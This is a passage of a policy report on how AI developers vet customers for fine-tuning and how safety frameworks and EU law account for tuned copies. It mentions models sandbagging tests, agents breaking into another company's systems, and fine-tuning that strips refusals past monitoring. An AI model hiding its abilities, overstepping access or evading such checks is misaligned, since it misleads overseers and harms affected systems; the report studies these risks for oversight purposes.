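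Section 34 gives Google no right to have people read these logs. Google's general online terms allow its staff to read prompts that software has flagged, but customers who have negotiated a master agreement with Google Cloud are exempt by default. Larger customers are more likely to have such an agreement. The exemption protects a big hospital's patient notes, but it also means that a thief who steals an account from a large, well-vetted company may face less human review than a small customer does.

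Google Cloud gave the Argon security model as its example of a model covered by Section 34. Its release notes later put the ordinary Gemini 4 Neon under Section 34 and the security version of Neon under Section 31, as a "Google Frontier Cyber Model". The use of a separate section suggests that Google wanted different, probably stricter, rules for models with fewer restrictions, but the label doesn't show what those rules are.

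Google requires more for other developers' models. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* overrides a customer's earlier choices about how Google handles the customer's prompts. Google promises 30 days' notice before applying the addendum to an existing, generally available feature. Someone authorised to bind the organisation must accept it once for each project. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers must also share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Some developers exempt approved projects from logging, so a vetted customer may be able to get less monitoring by passing more checks.

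Waiving logging and review for vetted customers is risky where the most likely misuser is a thief or an insider, because logs are among the few checks that can catch either. Reviewing vetted customers' jobs also takes little work. If 650 customers each ran one tuning job a month, an automated auditor with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag six or seven jobs a month, and one employee could ask the customers about them.

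When staff find a problem, Google may ask the customer for an explanation before suspending anything. This is the right first step if the account was stolen, because it alerts the victim. It works less well against an insider, who may be the person who replies. Revoking access stops further use of the model, but it can't recover an attack tool that the misuser has already copied out.

### Frontier tuning by arrangement

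OpenAI initially restricted GPT-4 tuning in this way. In November 2023 it announced an experimental programme and said that developers already tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply as quality and safety improved. It added that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before tuning produced a worthwhile gain. Past use of the service shows that a customer is serious about tuning, but it is weak evidence of their intentions. By August 2024 OpenAI had dropped the restriction for its newer flagship, GPT-4o.

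At the same time, OpenAI announced a Custom Models programme, in which its own researchers would work with a customer to train a version of GPT-4 and could change any stage of training. The programme was for organisations with billions of tokens of their own data, and OpenAI warned that places would be few and expensive. One customer was Harvey, the legal AI company, whose model OpenAI trained on a large body of US case law. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that lawyers preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. That figure comes from the company selling the service, and it doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done with good prompting and a good search tool.

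Custom training gives a developer the closest view of a customer, because the developer's own staff handle the data and run the training. An attacker would have to deceive those staff for months. But custom training costs far more than a small firm like Mako can afford.

Customers like Mako fitted better into the private beta of reinforcement tuning for GPT-5. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was working with dozens of customers to refine the method before a wider release. OpenAI had not yet released it more widely when it began closing its tuning platform, and a customer that joined that October will have had about fourteen months with the model before OpenAI retires it. Since OpenAI presented the beta as a way to improve the product, it probably chose customers more for the feedback they could give than for how safe they were.

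Microsoft offers tuning of GPT-5 only to approved customers, and it doesn't pass customers' content to the developers whose models it hosts. The host therefore has to do most of the checking, and the developer has to trust the result.

Google seems to have restricted tuning more to manage product launches than because it distrusted customers. Google Cloud at first gave tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only "limited support" but moved it to public preview about a month later, which it would be unlikely to do if it were worried about who was tuning the model. In November 2026 Google also dropped the allowlist for AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of genetic variants, so any Google Cloud project can now deploy it.

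Amazon's Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, relies largely on price to limit who uses it. A customer can start from a version of Amazon's Nova model saved partway through its training and mix its own data with Amazon's. Starting earlier lets a customer change more than ordinary tuning does, possibly including refusals, which developers normally train in near the end. Amazon reportedly charged $100,000 a year at launch, which deters casual misusers and most small firms, but a state or a successful ransomware gang could easily afford it.

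None of these arrangements provides good evidence on whether vetting works. Each was small or recent, and the companies describe the customers' results but not the applicants they turned away.

### Permissive variants

In 2026 developers increasingly did the specialised training themselves and vetted customers for the finished model. Google launched the Fairwind Program on September 2 with more than 650 partners. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), who runs security and privacy at Google, explained that the program is restricted to give defenders time to harden their systems before attackers get the same abilities. Governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies, and major technology platforms get access first.

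Partners may use the models for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis, as long as the purpose is defence or academic research. They began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google then released less restricted versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on the same days as the ordinary models, and a less restricted Neon five days after the ordinary one. Google took 79 days to open Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning, and by late November it had announced no tuning for Gemini 4. It was more willing to give vetted customers a less restricted flagship than to let them train one.

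OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, for customers who had passed further checks.

Anthropic sells Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. It built Fable for the public and lifted some safeguards for Mythos. Its Cyber Verification Program, which Google Cloud began offering in preview on September 14, lets verified organisations use Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 for defensive work without the usual restrictions on tasks that could serve either attack or defence. If those restrictions are filters outside the model, Anthropic can lift and restore them for each customer without retraining the model, which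 would make access easy to revoke.

A permissive variant and a tuned model meet different needs, as the table shows.

| What the customer wants | Permissive variant | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer refusals in security work | Available at once | Possible, but checks on training data may reject the examples |
| A house style or fixed format | Through the prompt | Through training |
| Skill learned from the customer's own data | Only from what fits in the prompt | From thousands of examples or scored attempts |
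| Normal safeguards in other fields | Developer can test and keep them | Training may weaken them |
| A newer model | Switch when the developer releases one | Train again, if the developer allows it |

The Gemini 4 security models accept about a million tokens, counting input and output together, so a security team could include many of its past reports in a prompt. The team can also pair the model with better tools, such as Google's CodeMender, an agent that finds software flaws, checks whether they are exploitable and writes fixes. Flynn notes that any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with Google's public models, so firms outside the programme can still use the tool without the permissive model. Mako would gain almost nothing from a permissive variant, because loosening a model's restrictions doesn't teach it to write kernels for a new chip.

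A stolen login is more dangerous when it gives access to a permissive variant. The hospital's tuned model is trained to code notes, perhaps with weaker refusals, whereas a Fairwind account would give a thief one of Google's strongest models, which would already do much of what an attacker wants. The risk also grows with the programme. If each of 650 partners gave 20 people access, there would be 13,000 users, and if one in a thousand lost control of an account each year, thieves would get into 13 accounts. This makes the rules on individual logins and tracking especially important.

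A developer could offer both permissive variants for security work and narrow, vetted tuning for customers like the hospital. Letting customers tune the permissive variant itself would be much riskier, since training could remove whatever safeguards the developer had kept.

### Small firms, researchers and rivals

Vetting a small customer costs nearly as much staff time as vetting a large one. Jesson paid 41 cents to tune GPT-4.1 mini, so even an hour-long check by an employee would cost many times the price of the job. Companies will therefore tend to vet the customers who spend most. Organisations apply to the Fairwind Program through their Google Cloud account team. When Dev_Team1 asked for tuning access, they were told to contact a sales representative "if you have one", or else to ask on another forum.

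This weakens the case for vetted tuning, because small specialist firms gain most from tuning a strong model. In the worked example, vetting with strict logins cut the added harm to a little over $6 million. But if half of the customers' $10 million gain belonged to firms that couldn't get through the process, the offer would be worth only $5 million to customers, too little to justify its risk. A developer can reduce the cost of vetting by checking small customers more lightly and giving them narrower models, such as one that can only return codes from a list. An automated identity check like the one OpenAI uses for individual security workers also costs far less than a meeting with a sales team.

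Academic researchers face a different problem, because legitimate research can look like misuse. Betley's group trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and a reviewer checking that file against a list of forbidden uses might well have rejected it. The Fairwind Program permits academic research, but universities aren't among the groups Flynn gives priority. Google's service terms also let customers publish benchmark results only if they include everything needed to repeat the test and allow Google to test the customers' own public products. A developer that vets researchers has a conflict of interest, because it decides who may look for faults in its model. An outside body could approve research projects instead, while the developer controls the login and the logs.

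Customers that compete with the developer also have reason to worry about vetting. Google's service terms forbid customers to use its generative AI to develop a similar or competing product, and Google may suspend a customer on suspicion alone. Such bans are common and partly meant to prevent copying, but Google, like OpenAI, also sells coding tools. A start-up that wants to tune a model for its own coding agent would have to describe its plans to a competitor, which would then decide whether to approve them. It would help to publish the criteria and have applications reviewed by staff who don't report to the product team. A start-up that still doesn't trust the process can tune an open model, though it would be starting from a weaker one.

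### When the government picks the customers

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of the strongest models, citing national security. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. It may have had little choice, since ordinary accounts don't record their users' citizenship. Even vetted customers would struggle with such a rule, because a large hospital or security firm is likely to employ people of many nationalities.

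On June 26, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, only to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with the government. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners, all approved by the Trump administration. Hours later, Anthropic said that the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The public had been without both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for two weeks. Mythos 5 returned first, despite being riskier, because the government could identify its users, while Fable 5 remained unavailable.

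Officials said that early access to the strongest models would let them identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models spread. They had grown more worried since Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that attackers could exploit. The restriction on Sol followed an executive order, issued that month, that set up voluntary testing before release.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said the arrangement should not become the long-term default, because it would keep the models from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners who could benefit from them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with no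 law, process or oversight.

The government can fairly reply that it knows things about foreign hackers that a company doesn't, and that it earns nothing from admitting a customer. But these points support giving companies a list of people to refuse, or testing a model before release, more than they support approving each customer. The order on Anthropic's models was also hard to reconcile with the evidence outsiders had seen. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, which backs Anthropic. He found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed. If he is right, shutting Fable down did very little to protect anyone.

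The restrictions were temporary. Google Cloud was selling a newer Fable by September 1, and its monitoring rules now cover every version of Sol. Neither restriction concerned tuning, but if a developer keeps a list of approved tuning customers, a government could easily take it over.

Altman's complaint also applies in part to companies. OpenAI didn't name the 20 customers, and a developer that chooses its own customers doesn't have to explain its choices. Google DeepMind says it will respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria" as soon as it can, but it doesn't promise anyone else an answer. A firm that Google turns down may never learn whether it failed a security check, competes with a Google product or was too small.

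## How safety frameworks count fine-tunability

Before letting anyone fine-tune a model, a developer should find out what they could turn it into. Larger developers address questions of this kind in safety frameworks, which are published accounts of which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how much of each it will tolerate, and what it will do when a model has more. Companies began publishing them in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

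Companies wrote these frameworks mainly to decide whether to release a new model. The frameworks cover the separate decision to open an existing model to fine-tuning much less thoroughly.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Suppose a developer asks its new model 100 questions about what goes wrong when people try to grow a particular pathogen. The model refuses to answer 80 of them and gets 6 right. That score shows the refusals work, at least against plain questions, but it's a poor measure of what the model could answer without them. A customer with tuning access may be able to train the refusals away for less than a dollar.

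The developer therefore makes a copy that doesn't refuse, usually by training the model a little further, and asks again. The copy gets 41 right. Then the developer tunes the copy on biology papers and worked solutions, as a determined customer might, and the score rises to 49. If the company's experts think a novice would start to get real help at about 45, the model is below that threshold when customers can only send it requests and above it when they can tune it.

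An invented example shows why a developer that sells tuning needs the last test, which measures what tuning adds. The rule $A + \delta < L$ requires a model's ability plus what tuning adds to be below the dangerous level. If $A$ is 41, $\delta$ is 8 and $L$ is 45, the model fails, because the total is 49. A developer that tested only the finished model would put $A$ at 6, and one that stopped at the refusal-free copy would leave out $\delta$, so both would wrongly pass the model.

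Testing the finished model is still useful for checking safeguards. However, in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI calls judging safeguards by re-running ability tests on the safeguarded model a "flawed approach" and says it will assess each safeguard separately.

### From a threat to a decision

The developer starts by choosing a threat. OpenAI counts only severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. The developer also chooses who would carry out the threat. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help in making a known weapon to a novice with only basic relevant training. The choice of person determines how the developer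 should tune its test copy, because a novice could upload published papers but couldn't write expert answers, while a state laboratory could do both.

Next the developer prepares the copy. OpenAI uses the highest-capability settings, the best available supporting software and a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals". For a hosted tuning service, the developer should ideally tune twice. One run, with the host's checks switched off, shows how dangerous a tuned copy could become. In the other, staff pose as a customer and submit the same harmful files to the live service to see how much of that danger gets past the checks. If customers can use reinforcement tuning, the staff should also try it with their own scoring function.

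OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea, through acquiring and growing the agent, to its release. They include questions on fixing failed laboratory procedures. OpenAI runs automated tests first, and for each it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory experiments.

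Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement. At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence. It then recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides.

What remains is to choose safeguards and who gets access. OpenAI lists three arguments a developer can make that people won't use a dangerous model to cause severe harm:

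1. Users can't get the harmful help, because the model refuses and withstands attempts to talk it round.
2. Monitoring catches misusers before they have done too much damage.
3. The people with access can be trusted.

Fine-tuning most weakens the argument that a model is safe because it refuses harmful requests. A developer that sells tuning of a dangerous model therefore has to rely mainly on monitoring and trust. OpenAI seems to recognize this, because its examples of conditions that could vary with its trust in a customer include "fine-tuning access", along with limits on usage and the release of weights. Its framework leaves room for vetted tuning of strong models, though OpenAI doesn't say what vetting would be enough.

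### OpenAI's conditions for testing tuned models

In its current framework, version 2, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI says it will fit its tests to the access it expects people to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". It also lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an already released model back under review. But OpenAI reviews the model again only if it judges that the change makes the existing reports on the model's abilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable".

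A footnote makes a second review less likely. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions "that we distill, fine-tune, or quantize" (quantizing means storing the weights less precisely to save memory) will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have increased significantly. The "we" suggests that OpenAI had its own variants in mind, but hosted tuning also takes place on OpenAI's machines, and the framework doesn't specify which rule covers it. The presumption would be wrong in the invented example, where the refusal-free copy scored 41, below the threshold, and the tuned copy scored 49.

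OpenAI promised more in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which committed it to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place, whether or not it planned to release the weights. When version 2 appeared, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document.

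Adler was largely right. OpenAI's new text keeps fine-tuning tests for open-weight models and allows them for others, but readers can no longer assume that OpenAI has run them on a closed model. Testing copies of a model that don't refuse requests partly makes up for this, but it doesn't show what a customer could add by fine-tuning on its own data, a service OpenAI was selling when it made the change.

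### Google DeepMind's silence on customers

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 17, 2026) mentions fine-tuning only as "safety fine-tuning", training that Google itself does to make a model safer. It doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers, although Google's cloud business was selling that service by then.

Some of Google's general rules could cover tuned copies if it chose to read them that way. Google says its tests should cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model", which fits a customer's tuned copy fairly well. It also reassesses new versions of a model that have gained important abilities. But it looks for such gains after its own training runs, using the model's size, origin and scores on general tests. A customer's tuning job could teach a model one dangerous skill and hardly change those scores.

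Google also defines a model by its original training run, so a tuned Gemini counts as the same model as the Gemini it came from. That makes sense for Google's own minor updates, but it could also mean that the assessment of the base model counts for every copy that customers tune.

Google warns that the "release or unauthorized modification of model weights" may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model, and its framework sets security levels to prevent this. The framework has no rules for customers who pay for tuning, although they also modify the weights, with Google's permission. Their training can weaken the model's refusals too, but it leaves Google's filters and account records in place.

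When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, in a form that outsiders could in principle check. An internal body must also approve any release outside the company. At a tracked level, which marks significant but less than severe harm, Google assesses the remaining risk without a safety case. Below both levels, it deems the risk acceptable. This last rule matters most for tuning because, by Google's account, every Gemini model it has opened to tuning was below the critical levels.

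### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's framework has changed most. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. It told its testers to assume that attackers might get past refusals or steal the weights, and so to test copies without safety training. They also had to allow for the resources a realistic attacker would have, including fine-tuning. This rule concerned fine-tuning by attackers, which Anthropic would imitate in its own tests, not a fine-tuning service for customers. Another rule required a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up, even if the model hadn't changed.

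Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The policy, now at version 3.4, is built around a roadmap of planned safety work and a series of Risk Reports, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, has been able since April to request such a review and approve the reviewers. Readers could learn more about fine-tuned copies of a model from a good report than from a general rule. For now, the policy has limited importance for customer fine-tuning, since the only Claude model Anthropic is known to have let customers fine-tune dates from 2024.

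Meta had the most reason to think about tuning, because until 2026 anyone could download its best model. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and assesses whether a model would make them possible. It committed to testing its models with the tools and supporting software an attacker might add, and to judging the risk based on how it planned to release them. For a downloadable model, that ought to include tuning by anyone who wants to. Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled one. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with adding more detail to the framework on identifying risks.

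| Framework | Where fine-tuning comes in | Whose tuning | If a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Tests if OpenAI will release the weights; possible new review when it enables tuning | Outsiders' tuning, imitated in OpenAI's tests; customers' tuning, as a trigger for review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
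| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | "Safety fine-tuning" as a safeguard | Google's own | Safety case and internal approval before outside release |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (replaced February 2026) | One of the resources an attacker might use | Attackers' tuning, imitated in Anthropic's tests | Stronger safeguards before further training or release |
| Meta, 2025 (since expanded) | Indirectly, through the planned form of release | Attackers' tuning, so far as Meta's tests imitate it | No release, or an end to development |

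Only OpenAI's framework covers the point when a developer opens a model to customer fine-tuning, and it lets OpenAI decide that nothing important has changed.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, is the fullest public example of a developer testing tuned copies. Before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in more than five years, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Its researchers trained out the model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning.

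For biology, they gave the model tasks related to creating a threat and let it search the web. For hacking, they had it practise on security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. They compared its results with those of closed models, mainly OpenAI's o3, and of leading open models from other developers.

The tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so it placed the tuned model below the threshold too. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it wasn't a substantial advance. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

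The reasoning is sound within limits. OpenAI has skilled staff, data and computers that very few attackers could match, so its result probably exceeds what most people could have achieved at the time. But the conclusion depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. If o3 was closer to helping a novice than OpenAI believed, the tuned model may have been too. The comparison with other open models also relies on a baseline that changes as new models are released.

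Most later open releases haven't followed this example. DeepSeek and Alibaba presented no comparable tests, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks as a precaution but published no test of what fine-tuning could add.

The companies that release the strongest open models have the least developed frameworks. None of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai was on METR's list of twelve. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks separately, giving an F to Mistral and DeepSeek and a D- to Z.ai and Alibaba. It said the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulations, since none of the three had published a full framework. So the frameworks that call for testing fine-tuned copies mostly belong to companies that keep their best models closed, which makes fine-tuning easiest to control.

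### The assessments behind hosted offers

OpenAI ran its worst-case test on an open-weight model. No comparable test seems to be public for the closed models that OpenAI and its rivals have charged customers to fine-tune.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's abilities and risks, less than two weeks before it let customers fine-tune the model in August 2024. Its tests for severe risks had used several methods to draw out the model's abilities, including custom training where relevant, as its framework then required. So OpenAI may well have known roughly what a fine-tuned GPT-4o could do. But the card was about releasing the model, and OpenAI's announcement of fine-tuning listed its checks on customers' models but gave no results from them.

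OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month as version 2 of the framework, without a system card. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need one. Any framework that focuses on frontier models has this weakness, because the models developers let customers fine-tune are usually behind the frontier. OpenAI's reasoning was fair for the untuned model, which was weaker than o3, but it leaves the public with no account of what capabilities a customer could add by fine-tuning.

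Claude 3 Haiku is the least worrying case. In March 2024 Anthropic placed the Claude 3 family below the level at which its policy required extra safeguards against weapons misuse, and Haiku was the smallest of the three models. Amazon's service offered tuning of Haiku, apparently without any assessment of tuned copies. With a model that weak, the main untested risk was probably that tuned copies would stop refusing harmful requests or give bad advice, rather than help with weapons.

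Google had more to explain when it let cloud customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best model at the time, because its own tests had put the model over the alert threshold for hacking, though below the critical level. In principle, a customer's training could raise the model to the critical level before Google next tested it. Google seems to have published no test of how much tuning could increase the capabilities of Gemini 2.5 Pro or, later, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

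Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than a model card and has separate parts on drawing out the model's abilities, outside testing, and whether the model deliberately underperforms in tests. If Google lets customers fine-tune Argon, it could add a test of fine-tuned copies to a report like this without much trouble.

Developers may have done private assessments in any of these cases. They have good reasons not to publish recipes for making a model more dangerous, but they could report how far the tuned copy's score rose, and whether it stayed below the threshold, while revealing little about the method. OpenAI published that much for gpt-oss.

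### Tests that fall short of determined users

Critics of these tests doubt that a company's staff, testing for a few weeks before a launch, will find everything that outsiders find over a year or two. The developers agree. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and Google DeepMind writes that other people may put "significantly more effort" into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them.

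Time makes the problem worse for tunable models, since customers keep them for a long while and training methods improve. Suppose a developer's best tuned copy scores 43 against a threshold of 45, and better methods add a point every four months. The model reaches the threshold after eight months, and OpenAI has kept GPT-4.1 open to tuning for longer than that. A developer should therefore leave a margin $m$ for later progress and open a model only when

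$$A + \delta + m < L$$

A developer could also retest its models on a schedule. Anthropic's old six-month rule roughly required this. OpenAI now promises to reassess "as needed", which is easier to put off.

A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model that performs differently in a test than in use, and it responds by either finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or assuming a cautiously high score. Training the model on the dangerous task may also help, since rewarding good answers leaves it less room to hold back, but this is inferred from how training works and isn't guaranteed.

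A developer's tests can also overestimate the risk of hosted tuning. Its experts can write better training data than a lone amateur and can switch off filters that a customer can't. Their score therefore probably overstates what an amateur will get out of the service, though it probably understates what a well-funded state could. The overestimate may matter more, since the state could probably tune an open model anyway, while the hospital could lose access to a model because of what OpenAI's or Google's best biologists managed to do with it.

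### One assessment and thousands of training files

Customers choose their own data after the developer has finished testing, and nobody can run a month of weapons tests on each tuned model.

A worst-case test avoids much of this problem for dangerous capabilities. If the developer has trained a copy as hard as it can on weapons material and the copy is still below the threshold, fine-tuning on a hospital's patient notes, or on most attackers' files, is very unlikely to push the model over it. This holds only while the developer's data is better than the customer's, so a customer with rare data on a dangerous subject could in theory produce a more capable model than the one the developer tested.

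The method offers much less protection against emergent misalignment. A worst-case result in biology doesn't show how a model fine-tuned as a school tutor will treat its pupils. Only tests on the tuned model itself can reveal such misalignment, and the host has to repeat them for each fine-tuning job.

The framework's weapons tests are thorough, and the developer runs them on its own copies of the model. The host also tests each customer's fine-tuned model, but those tests are quick, and OpenAI's have no category specific to biological or chemical weapons. A developer could close part of this gap by adding a short weapons test to the check on each fine-tuned model and having a person review any that scores well above the original.

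Customer fine-tuning also fits awkwardly into a safety framework organised by stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. Hosted fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already passed both reviews.

### Promises a company can change

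The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. Announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) called it "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks". Under earlier versions, Anthropic would have paused development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent advocates, which may explain the tone. But anyone can check Anthropic's change by comparing the two versions.

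Several clauses let developers make exceptions without rewriting their frameworks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor. Google attaches fewer conditions, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". Anyone can tune an open model without safeguards, so once a good one exists, that reasoning would justify almost any hosted tuning offer for a model of similar ability. Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided it judges the model still to be far from the critical level.

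The people who do the testing don't make the final decision either. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leadership can decide without its Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to do this. The board can reverse a decision, but only if it learns of the decision and objects.

OpenAI only partly kept these promises with Astra, its most capable model in the summer of 2026. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development of such a model until it had specified the necessary safeguards. On August 18, 2026, with Astra approaching that level in hacking, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was on its way. Two weeks later, in the blog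 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed the model at Critical and linked to the old framework. It set out the safeguards it now required in that post rather than in an updated framework.

But OpenAI did make sacrifices. Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%, and in November OpenAI said it had paused some internal training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A company that saw its framework only as publicity would hardly have done that. OpenAI acted after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, when the danger was publicly known and customers and officials were watching.

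A missing test of fine-tuned copies attracts no such attention. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its general promise to run one. The change took up a few words in a 21-page document, and a former employee pointed it out.

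## How laws and official guidance treat fine-tuning

Since January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates powerful models directly. These laws neither require nor forbid a developer to let customers fine-tune its best model. They can still affect the decision, because a developer may have to account for customers' fine-tuning before it releases a model, and may be responsible for what a tuned copy does afterwards.

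### Duties before release in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a special class, models "with systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's provider (the company that puts it on the market) must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

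That list doesn't mention tuning by customers, so a lot depends on how the European Commission interprets it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run as part of one lifecycle. The provider must keep assessing risk throughout, and the Commission suggests more thorough work before key decisions, which presumably include opening a finished model to tuning. This duty is stronger than the one in OpenAI's framework, under which OpenAI reviews a model again only if it judges that its earlier reports no longer apply.

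The Commission also won't take a model out of the class because of its safeguards. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, but not that refusals and filters have removed the danger. This is the right approach for tunable models, since customers can train the refusals away.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Providers don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must test for the abilities a realistic misuser could draw out of a model, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one way to draw them out. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, to a degree that depends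 partly on how they distribute the model.

A signatory that sells tuning of a model in this class should therefore have tuned a test copy itself, and should have safeguards that still work if a hostile customer tunes the model. Refusals alone probably wouldn't qualify, because Qi and colleagues removed them easily, but filters and account checks might. The Code also lists staged access, such as opening a model to vetted users first, as a possible safeguard. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission and don't have to publish them, so outsiders can't tell whether Google, for instance, has tuned test copies of its Flash models for this purpose.

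Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the rules for models that were on the market before August 2025. OpenAI sold tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are all older than that, but the tuned versions will be gone by mid-January 2027, before the deadline. Google's Gemini 3 Flash models are newer, so the duties already apply to any of them in the class.

### When a customer becomes the provider

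A company that changes someone else's model can become the provider of the changed version. The Commission says this should happen only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The table applies that test to some invented jobs on an invented model, which has 200 billion weights and took $10^{25}$ operations to train. A third of that is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a job on $T$ tokens needs

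$$C \approx 6 \times (2 \times 10^{11}) \times T$$

| Job | Tokens processed | Operations | How far below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples of 500 tokens, ten passes | 50,000 | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | About 55 million times |
| A hospital's 5,000 notes of 1,000 tokens, three passes | 15 million | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | About 185,000 times |
| A very large hosted job | About 830 million | $10^{21}$ | About 3,300 times |
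| A job that reaches the line | About 2.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | At the line |

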